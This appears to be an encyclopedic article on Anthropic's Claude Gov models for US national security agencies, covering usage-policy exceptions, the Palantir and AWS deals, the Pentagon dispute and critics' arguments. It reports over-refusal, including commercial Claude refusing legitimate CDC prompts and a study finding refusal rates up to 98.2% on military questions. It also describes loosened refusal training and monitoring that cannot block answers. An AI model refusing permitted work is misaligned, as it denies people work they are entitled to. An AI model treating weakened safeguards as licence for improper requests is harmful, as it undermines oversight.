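# Anthropic's Claude Gov models and the dispute over its safety claims

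## Anthropic's safety claims and its first government work, 2021 to early 2025

Claude Gov is a set of AI models that the San Francisco company Anthropic built for US national security agencies and announced in June 2025. The models are versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They can summarise documents, answer questions, write computer code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic sells ordinary Claude to the public and to businesses, while Claude Gov runs on government systems, including classified ones, under separate contract terms. Those terms ban lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the bans led to a public break in early 2026 with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September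 2025). The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic responded with two lawsuits, which have had opposite results.

The dispute drew attention partly because Anthropic had always presented itself as the AI developer most committed to safety. Critics say that a product for spies and soldiers contradicts that image. How right they are depends on what Anthropic had promised and what it had already agreed to do for the government before Claude Gov existed.

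### The founding and the safety pitch

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in January 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research. He explained the split in a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). By 2019 and 2020, he said, the group had measured how language models improve across many tasks as developers use more computing power and data. They expected the trend to hold even for models that cost billions of dollars to train, with large effects on the economy and national security. They did not think OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building such a technology well, he said.

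Amodei worried about controlling the models, which are statistical systems that are hard to predict and make reliable, and about how individuals and nation-states would use them. These problems occur separately more often than talk of "AI safety" suggests. A model that does exactly what its developers intended can still serve a bad purpose, and erratic behavior can harm a customer whose purposes are good.

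The founders set the company up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose and whose directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This form gives directors some protection if they turn down profitable business, but it does not specify which business they should turn down.

Anthropic's public statements emphasized safety from early on. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) opens with "Safety is core to Anthropic's mission" and includes the sentence "Our mission is to make safe AI systems". In mid-2024, the company announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it was opening Claude to intelligence agencies. There it described its mission as "to build reliable, interpretable, steerable AI systems", using three adjectives that all concern control.

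At the Council on Foreign Relations, the presider, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would call the mission marketing, and asked for examples. Amodei said Anthropic had funded research into the inner workings of models for about four years with no commercial return. He said it had also trained Claude to follow a written set of principles, a method called constitutional AI. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, he said, Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He also said Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to tighten security and deployment rules as models become more dangerous.

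The delayed release is the most persuasive of these examples, since Anthropic may have given up the fame that went to ChatGPT. But this is Amodei's account of his own company, and none of the examples concerns which customers Anthropic would refuse or what uses it would forbid, so one has to look at its contracts for that.

### Contract terms and trained refusals

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in the version that took effect in June 2024, is the set of contract terms that restricts what customers may do with Claude. It covers everyone from single users to large businesses. Among other things, customers may not use Claude to design or produce weapons, track a person's location or communications without consent, manage a battlefield, predict who will commit crimes, or pick out material for a government to censor. Anthropic's Trust and Safety team monitors for violations, and the company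 can slow, suspend or end a customer's access.

Anthropic also protects against misuse by training Claude to refuse certain requests, whatever the user has or has not signed. If an engineer asks for help with a bomb and the training fails, Claude will answer, and the usage policy does not prevent this. The policy only gives Anthropic grounds to close the account afterwards, if Anthropic finds out.

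In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated training and the usage policy as separate layers of protection in commercial Claude. A layer of monitoring software between them can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

The layers are separate, so Anthropic can relax a contract without changing the model, and the model may still refuse a customer who has written permission. Anthropic can also keep a ban in the contract that the software doesn't enforce, as it did with the Pentagon. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was a purely contractual limit, that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means, and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

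### The 2024 exceptions for government agencies

The 2023 policy made no special provision for governments. It banned work on weapons and allowed US police forces little beyond office tasks and the search for missing persons. It also barred businesses from gathering information on a person or group in order to track, target or identify them. Much intelligence work consists of gathering such information, so an intelligence agency that kept to those terms could have used Claude for paperwork but for little of its main work.

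In June 2024 Anthropic added a clause to the policy that let it tailor the restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" to the customer's public mission and legal powers. It could do this if the remaining restrictions and safeguards were adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The company would decide each case itself, and the published policy no longer fully described what a government customer may do.

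Anthropic announced its first use of this power the same month, allowing selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and providing early warning of military activities, which would open "a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter them". All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's help page on the exceptions also lists domestic surveillance as still forbidden.

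Anthropic offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, the two smaller Claude 3 models. Agencies could get them through Amazon Web Services (AWS), either in GovCloud, its separate cloud for government work, or in its marketplace for the intelligence agencies.

Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 under its responsible scaling policy. The levels are modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a Level 2 model poses risks comparable to those of other technologies, while a Level 3 model could let an unskilled person do work towards chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take something like a doctorate in virology. The limit excluded none of Anthropic's models at the time, because the company had no Level 3 model. Amodei was still saying in 2025 that its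 models were at Level 2 and approaching Level 3.

As announced, the exceptions were quite narrow, covering one activity for a few agencies and leaving the ban on weapons intact. However, the help page introduces foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example", which leaves room for other exceptions in agreements that outsiders cannot read. By January 2026, according to the District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy that applied to the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

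In 2024 Anthropic described new service agreements but no new model, so even an analyst with every permission was still using a Claude trained for the general public. Models trained for such users came later, with Claude Gov.

### Palantir, Amazon and the classified networks

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude. Palantir is a data analysis company that has worked mainly for government and military customers. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 model families. Palantir supplied a secure environment to run Claude in and its AI Platform, the software through which agency staff would use Claude on their own data. AWS supplied the cloud and SageMaker, its service for running machine learning models. Claude had become available on Palantir's platform earlier that month.

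Palantir's environment had a Pentagon security rating called Impact Level 6. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* (TechCrunch, 2024) reports that systems with this rating can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called Palantir "the first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments".

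The deal drew criticism, although the tasks Anthropic and Palantir listed were analysts' work: processing large amounts of data quickly, finding patterns, reviewing and preparing documents, and helping officials make time-sensitive decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Sankar's example was an insurance customer that had used 78 AI agents built on Claude and Palantir's platform to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours. The companies spoke of "responsible AI" but listed no forbidden uses.

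Anthropic went through Palantir because software needs accreditation to run on a classified network. Accreditation is slow to get, and few companies hold it at the higher levels. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms already experienced in government contracting had a head start as Washington rushed to adopt AI. Anthropic lacked that experience, and the Pentagon's vetting for its Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. Using a partner's accreditation was much quicker, and Anthropic did it again in April 2025, when Palantir announced that the Claude application would run inside its accredited environment for federal agencies, this time at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

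The Pentagon was getting Claude through a contractor, Palantir, so Anthropic's terms reached it only indirectly, which mattered later. Anthropic's general commercial terms require the customer to follow the usage policy and to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own customers and end users follow it too. Anthropic's terms for government sales through a reseller are a little firmer, holding both the customer and its users to the policy. Both sets of terms require the customer to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information to support compliance. Palantir's contract may differ from both, but the Northern District of California court found that the Pentagon's platform partners were the ones that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

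Anthropic can see signs of misuse by an ordinary business customer and cut off the account, but it cannot see what an analyst does on a classified network. If the analyst broke the policy, Anthropic would have to hear of it from somebody else and then take it up with Palantir, the contractor that promised to obey the policy and that makes its money from the analyst's employer. The terms therefore depended on the good faith of two other organisations, though none of this shows that anyone broke them. A Pentagon official could also use Claude for months without having negotiated any restrictions with Anthropic.

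### The argument that democracies should lead

In June 2024 Anthropic justified its government work as a public service, citing better services for citizens, advance warning for diplomats, and support for "peace and security". That October Amodei made a harder-edged argument in a long essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". Anders Corr (2025) quotes the essay's main passages and endorses Amodei's plan in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*.

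Amodei expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but saw "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace, because AI can help either side of a conflict. Authoritarian states already use digital technology for propaganda and surveillance, and a world in which they also had the most powerful AI seemed to him "too terrible to contemplate". He therefore argued that democracies had to develop it first. He proposed that a coalition of them secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would then use AI "to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy (the carrot).

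Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that "AI companies in the US and other democracies must have better models" than China's. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and expected that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get the chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and perhaps permanently, since AI systems can help to build better ones. He added in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science or medicine, only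 to prevent "military dominance".

The January essay argues for export controls and does not mention selling Claude to the Pentagon. The October essay comes closer, because a coalition cannot gain military superiority from AI unless somebody supplies its armed forces with it. Amodei made the connection himself in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that he believed in "using AI to defend the United States and other democracies" and that Anthropic had "therefore worked proactively" to supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The argument is also convenient for a company that sells AI to governments, which is a reason to read it carefully but not to think it false.

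In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and against the interests of US national security, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. Amodei's own remarks also provide some grounds for an objection. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it, and that testing beforehand cannot make them sure. A country that hurries such systems into its armed forces to stay ahead of a rival takes on that uncertainty where mistakes do the most harm. Anthropic had once held back a product for six months to avoid starting a race among companies, but by 2025 its chief executive was arguing that democracies had to win a race among states. The positions are compatible if, as Amodei believed, the race was coming anyway and losing it would be the worst outcome. But his argument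 covers only who should have the strongest AI. Anthropic was relying on its contracts to settle what a democratic government may do with it.

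## What the Claude Gov models are and how they differ from ordinary Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic did not announce the models publicly until June. Press reports date the announcement to 5 June, but Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) is dated 6 June.

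### The June 2025 announcement

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it, and access was limited to people working in classified environments. Anthropic said it had built the models based on feedback from its government customers. It suggested using them for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment, a wider range than the foreign intelligence analysis it had allowed a year earlier. In February 2026 Amodei said the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude for modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. He also said Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to supply custom models to national security customers.

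According to the announcement, Claude Gov improves on ordinary Claude in four ways. It refuses less often when working with classified information, understands intelligence and defence documents better, is more skilled in the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interprets complex cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis. Any specialised customer might ask for the last three, but fewer refusals are a more delicate matter for a company with Anthropic's reputation, because refusing is one of the main ways Claude protects against misuse.

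Anthropic gave no figures for these improvements. It also did not name the Claude models on which it based Claude Gov or explain how it trained them.

### Training and refusals

Claude Gov has a version of each protection in commercial Claude (training, monitoring software and the usage policy), but Anthropic has loosened all of them. It has explained the change in training mostly through examples. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of the two lawsuits, says that Claude Gov has different safety guardrails from standard Claude and gives the example of classified material, which the commercial versions may refuse to work with.

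It makes sense for ordinary Claude to be cautious with classified material, because someone who pastes a document marked "secret" into a public chatbot is probably mishandling it or has no right to it. On a classified network, many documents carry such markings, and a model that refused to work with them would be close to useless.

The same problem can arise in work that involves no secrets. In 2025, the commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the prompts, but an epidemiologist's question about how a pathogen spreads, or why a vaccine fails against it, can read much like a question from someone planning an attack. A model trained for the public has little besides the text to distinguish the two. More permissive contract terms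 alone would not have helped the CDC, because the refusals came from the software.

Anthropic says that once it learned of the problem, it worked promptly with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited the agency's mission and expertise. The problem was still only "almost resolved" in emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began in December 2025. The government's lawyers later cited the episode against Anthropic, but the court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

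The episode shows why an agency might need a special version of Claude, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic built Claude Gov, which was reserved for classified environments, since the CDC is not an intelligence agency. It also raises the question of how far the change in refusals extends. For instance, the contract terms for Pentagon work came to allow offensive cyber operations, but that permission is of little use if the model refuses to help. Anthropic may well have trained the model to refuse less there too, but the announcement mentions only classified information.

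### The constitution and the safety tests

Outsiders can read the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from ordinary Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026. Anthropic wrote the document for "mainline, general-access" models, but says that some of its models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. The company says it will keep evaluating how best to make those models meet the document's core objectives.

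The passage does not name the models it excludes. Claude Gov is a specialised model that the public cannot use, so it falls outside the constitution's stated scope and is probably one of the models Anthropic had in mind. Much of the constitution may still describe Claude Gov, since it is a version of Claude, but outsiders cannot tell which parts do. The constitution is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves.

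Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but it did not name the tests or give results. Even if the claim is true, it is hard to interpret, because models that take the same tests can be held to different standards. One common kind of safety test counts how often a model declines requests that it should decline. Anthropic built Claude Gov to decline less, so on some of these tests it may well score worse than ordinary Claude by design. Anthropic then has to decide which of the worse scores are acceptable.

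More is public about the tests that others carry out. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that outside cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with that of baseline models and with human responses. Anthropic's role is to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and it does not perform or supervise the testing.

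These evaluations do test whether the model works, and the Pentagon has good reason to make them strict, since errors would harm its own people. But they are a poor check on misuse, because an agency testing a model for its own purposes has no particular reason to ask whether Anthropic would approve of those purposes.

### Monitoring without intervention

Claude Gov has a much reduced version of the monitoring software in commercial Claude. This version records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block an answer or affect the model in any other way. Anthropic cannot see the scores, though presumably the agency or the contractor that runs the system can.

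If an analyst asked Claude Gov to search the phone records of a million Americans for people with certain political views, the safeguard might record a high score. Nobody at Anthropic would know about it, and the model would continue unless its training led it to refuse.

Anthropic's lawyers stated the company's position more broadly in the brief, writing that once the Pentagon is using a model in military operations, Anthropic can neither operate nor read any of the systems that monitor the model. They mentioned classifiers, which sort text by risk, and probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity.

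### The usage terms

The Pentagon's contract made its use of Claude Gov subject to Anthropic's usage policy and an addendum for government work. Anthropic says it has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy.

By January 2026, these terms allowed intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, which went well beyond the 2024 exceptions. Those exceptions covered only analysis, the study of information an agency already holds, whereas collection means obtaining new information. An offensive cyber operation may involve breaking into a foreign network, which Anthropic's public terms would forbid almost anyone else from doing.

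The ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not cover surveillance of foreigners at any scale, and the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, as "autonomous" is usually understood, does not cover attacks in which a person decides to fire. Anthropic says the addendum had other prohibitions, and some of these may have covered such cases. Anthropic also says that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to any of the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov.

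### After Anthropic hands over the model

Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these terms, because its role in the deployment ends once it supplies the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its lawyers say that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change a model running there.

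A deployed model also does not drift or get worse by itself, because the numbers that determine how it responds are set in training and stay fixed after deployment. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one and replace the old one completely, so it cannot send out a small update overnight. The replacement must pass the Pentagon's evaluations before anyone uses it in operations.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own court declarations, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere, though the Pentagon had just as strong an interest in showing that it could. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a declaration that Anthropic could affect how its models work both before and after delivery. Anthropic replied that its engineers could reach a deployed model only with security clearances and the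 Pentagon's permission and oversight. The District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed, and noted that the government had retreated from its claims about a back door. Anthropic's account is probably right, since the government runs the systems and could have produced contrary evidence.

Anthropic does keep its influence over the next version. The majority gave this more weight in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which went against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges answered the point about the kill switch by observing that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever.

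The arrangement protects the Pentagon from a supplier switching off its product in the middle of an operation, but it also prevents Anthropic from stopping a use that breaks the contract or quickly repairing a dangerous fault. The company's best chance to prevent either problem is before delivery, when it decides what the model will refuse.

### Clearances and contracts in 2025

The Pentagon and other agencies expanded their dealings with Anthropic while the restrictions were in force. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that vets contractors, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. The company says its personnel also received clearances.

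In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, authorised Claude for sensitive work on cloud systems at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest certifications for unclassified information. An Anthropic representative mentioned the FedRAMP authorisation in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* and said the company had developed Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community. A FedRAMP authorisation concerns how well a service protects data, so it isn't evidence of what the model will or won't agree to do.

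The largest agreement came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in July 2025. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype agreement under which the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million. Anthropic was to work with the Pentagon to find where advanced AI would be most useful, then build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, and it can change both what a model knows and how it behaves. The two sides would also try to anticipate how adversaries might use AI. They would exchange performance data and operational feedback, which would give Anthropic some view of how its models were doing, but only through what the Pentagon chose to share.

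Anthropic linked the award to its record on safety, saying that rigorous testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. In the same announcement, it said that agencies across the national security community were already using Claude Gov on Amazon's cloud. A week earlier, it had announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff.

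In August 2025 Anthropic and the GSA announced an agreement to supply all three branches of the federal government. In an order, the District Court for the Northern District of California called the product Claude Gov. This is a little puzzling because in June Anthropic had limited those models to people who work in classified environments, and most employees of Congress and the courts do not. Either Anthropic had widened access by then or the court was using the name loosely for a broader government product. The order also quotes a Department of Veterans Affairs notice that calls the version the department had been using "Claude for Government".

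## The charge that Claude Gov contradicts Anthropic's safety claims

When Anthropic made a deal with Palantir and Amazon in November 2024, seven months before it announced Claude Gov, critics accused it of abandoning its safety claims. The technology site Futurism began its report with "So much for putting safety first" and said the alliance felt at odds with Anthropic's claim to put "safety at the frontier". It disliked the choice of Palantir as a partner because Palantir had won a $480 million Army contract that year for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets. It also thought chatbots were an odd choice for secret work, given their reputation for leaking sensitive information and "hallucinating", or making up facts.

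People who worry about AI catastrophe disagreed about the deal. Its defenders said anyone who takes such risks seriously has to work with the US government, which would otherwise buy AI elsewhere or build its own. They also said intelligence analysis was a fairly benign use. Opponents said Anthropic apparently wanted to prevent only unintended harm from AI, and would let its customers use it to do harm on purpose.

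Few critics addressed Claude Gov by name before 2026. The OECD's *Anthropic launches Claude Gov for U.S. national security agencies*, a page in its AI incident monitor, lists 19 articles about the launch, most with ordinary product-news headlines. Fast Company asked "What could possibly go wrong?" about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Reports such as Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Gov* (2025) mentioned critics of government AI, who complained about facial recognition, predictive policing and biased welfare algorithms. Those problems are real but have little to do with a language model that reads classified documents. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) did not single out Claude Gov until February 2026, and The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* came after the break with the Pentagon.

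The more serious critics of 2024 and 2025 objected to military uses of commercial AI in general and cited Anthropic as one example. Several of their arguments came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had worked on safety at OpenAI. The journalist Hayden Field interviewed her in September 2025 for a podcast listed on the institute's site as *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. Field said that companies that had "seemed to champion safety and ethics in their mission statements" were now selling technology for military use. OpenAI, for instance, had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024.

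### Arming a military while warning of catastrophe

The broadest charge is that a company that thinks AI could be catastrophic should not supply it to an army. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper by AI Now researchers, argues that worry about AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has crowded out a needed discussion of how militaries already use AI, such as for surveillance and finding targets. It adds that commercial models contain personal information from their training data, which an adversary could use to find targets, and that they give attackers new ways into the military systems that use them. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced eight months later, lacks that separation because it is a version of a commercial model, even though only government agencies can use it.

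The robotics researcher Missy Cummings argued in a December 2025 conference paper that government agencies should ban generative AI from any role in controlling or guiding a weapon, because language models make too many mistakes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Anthropic's main reply is Amodei's argument that democracies need the strongest AI. Scientific American quotes him as supporting national defence "in all ways except" those that would make the country "more like our autocratic adversaries". When Claude Gov came out, Anthropic also pointed to the remaining bans in its usage policy, such as the one on weapons development.

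To show that Anthropic is a hypocrite, a critic has to show that it broke a principle it professed. Opposition to military work is a poor candidate, because Amodei called for democracies to have military superiority in October 2024, a month before the Palantir deal, and so the company had not hidden its view by the time of Claude Gov. Critics who find that view reckless, as Tegmark did, disagree with Anthropic's principles, which the company may be following even if they are badly wrong.

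Anthropic's record before October 2024 is less consistent. Its 2023 policy banned weapons work and made no exceptions for governments. The company added exceptions in June 2024, before Amodei had published the argument that best explains them. A customer or employee who joined in 2023 could fairly say that the company had changed. But Anthropic announced the change, and revising a policy publicly is not obviously dishonest.

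Cummings's objection is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had described its mission as building "reliable" systems and no developer can promise that a language model will not produce false statements. But Cummings was talking about weapons, and in late 2025 Anthropic's general policy still forbade using Claude to make them. In an analyst's work, a false statement is dangerous mainly if nobody checks it.

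### Whether "refuse less" means weaker safeguards

Some press reports, including National Technology News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Gov models for US defence and intelligence agencies*, described Claude Gov as having "looser guardrails". Anthropic did not use that phrase in its announcement, where it made the narrower claim that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Critics treat the two descriptions as equivalent, arguing that refusals are a safeguard and Claude Gov has fewer of them. Anthropic replied that the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, called them "safe, reliable, and capable".

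A refusal improves safety only if the model was right to refuse. Suppose an agency sends a model 90 legitimate requests and 10 improper ones. Ordinary Claude might refuse 40 of the legitimate requests and 9 of the improper ones. A special version that refused only 5 legitimate requests and the same 9 improper ones would refuse less and be no less safe. A version that refused 5 legitimate requests and only 2 improper ones would also "refuse less", but it would be much more dangerous. Anthropic's wording fits both versions, and the company gave no figures that would distinguish between them.

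There were probably many needless refusals to remove. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 31 public and 3 military models on legitimate questions from US Army and special forces veterans. The highest rates were 98.2% for outright refusals and 21.3% for evasive answers. The paper favours military models that never refuse, which is further than Anthropic has said it wants to go.

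Anthropic's defenders can add that an agency has vetted the people who use Claude Gov, so the model can treat their requests with less suspicion. Vetting helps against malicious or careless strangers, but not when an agency itself orders something improper. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and the people who ran that programme had the required clearances.

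The critics were right that Claude Gov has weaker safeguards, but the sentence they quoted is not good evidence for it. The cut-down monitoring software, which cannot block an answer, is better evidence. It is still unknown how far the training has weakened Claude's resistance to improper requests, as opposed to requests that involve secret material.

### Safety claims about a secret product

Critics also complain that outsiders cannot check any of this. At the launch, Anthropic declined to say which agencies were using Claude Gov, how long they had been using it, or how many people had access.

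AI Now had raised a related problem two months earlier in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). It argued that the "capabilities evaluations" AI companies run on their models are too narrow to show that a model is safe and fit for its purpose, and that some have little to do with defence. Military engineers normally require verification and validation, meaning evidence that a system meets its specification and does the job it is for. If AI Now is right, "the same rigorous safety testing" offers little reassurance even if Anthropic did all of it, because tests for a public chatbot don't show that a model is fit for threat assessment.

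Khlaaf more sharply attacked another of Anthropic's safety measures, a classifier meant to keep Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf calls the promised protection "security theater", arguing that a model has only the information in its training data, so if Claude's data contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. That may be too hasty, since a capable model might piece together something dangerous from public sources. But outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because they would need to know the secrets to recognise them in an answer.

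The charge mostly holds. Anthropic's only reply at the launch was the single sentence about testing. Secrecy excuses part of the silence, because no intelligence agency would let a supplier publish its prompts. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not name the Claude models it started from, list its tests, or publish refusal rates on unclassified questions. The company publishes test results for its ordinary models in documents called system cards, and Amodei cited two of them in October 2025 as proof of progress on political bias. Anthropic released nothing similar with the Claude Gov announcement.

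Anthropic is also most open to the charge of inconsistency here. It supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols, and Amodei has praised the company's record of communicating "frequently and transparently". Publishing a general protocol is a smaller commitment than publishing results for every model, so Anthropic has not broken its word. But it has asked people to take its most sensitive product on trust, even though it says the public should not have to trust AI companies in this way.

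The usage terms have the same weakness. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions for government agencies left its ban on disinformation campaigns in place. But social media platforms' rules against such campaigns did not stop the US military from secretly using the platforms during the Covid-19 pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's vaccine. A written ban may well have no more effect than those rules did on a classified network where the supplier cannot monitor compliance.

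### Safety as a sales pitch

Critics also say that talk of safety helps Anthropic sell AI, and that selling it to the military speeds up an arms race. In 2024 Futurism wondered whether the company was "simply following the money" as it sought a valuation of $40 billion. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether it was hypocritical to express "appropriate fear" of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

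The evidence on motive is mixed. Anthropic uses safety as a selling point, as it did when it announced the Pentagon agreement in July 2025, but a company can sincerely believe its own sales pitch. Reed Albergotti (2025), technology editor of the news site Semafor, wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that, judging from his long experience of corporate spin, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". This is a reporter's impression, but his earlier work had not been especially favorable to the company.

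The Pentagon's money was also a weaker motive than it looks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) put Anthropic's annual revenue run rate at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months before. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so each year it would bring in at most about 1.4% of that amount. The prestige and political goodwill may have mattered more to Anthropic than the money.

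The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but thinks the company does harm anyway. In Shapira's view, their sincerity makes things worse, because a cynical company would give the AI race less respectability. He accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", which seems to mean making a possibly unsolvable problem look manageable: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but said it would be better if no company were moving towards superintelligence.

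Amodei answers that there are "products we will not build and risks we will not take", no matter how much money they might make. As an example, he says Anthropic gives up significant revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. The lost revenue is a real cost, but the restriction doesn't address the complaint about an arms race, since it is meant to help the United States win.

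Anthropic probably brought forward the use of AI in classified military work, perhaps by a year, though a rival might have moved faster if Anthropic had stayed out. The military would have had language models without Anthropic, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 and signed its own $200 million Pentagon contract that June. But Scientific American notes that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run on classified networks, in late 2024. The tools of OpenAI, Google and xAI were still not running on the military's classified networks in early 2026. The critics offer little evidence on whether Anthropic's head start made China or anyone else hurry.

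### The complaint that Anthropic was too strict

Officials in the Trump administration had the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was not willing enough to serve the government. In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had recently refused to exempt contractors working with federal law enforcement from its usage restrictions. The contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The restrictions limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said the refusals had deepened hostility to Anthropic inside the administration.

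The contractors could not easily switch to another supplier because, the officials said, Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work. Albergotti contrasted this with ordinary software such as Microsoft Office, where an agency can use Excel to list either pencils or weapons.

The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, and said the rules were vague enough to allow this. The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in law enforcement, whereas OpenAI's banned only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that lawful police monitoring is allowed. The suspicion of political bias is weaker, because the ban on domestic surveillance was already in Anthropic's terms in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Anthropic declined to comment.

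The report also gives some reason to doubt the charge that Anthropic's restrictions are only for show. The company turned away government work while it was courting Washington, and this account came from annoyed officials who had no reason to flatter it.

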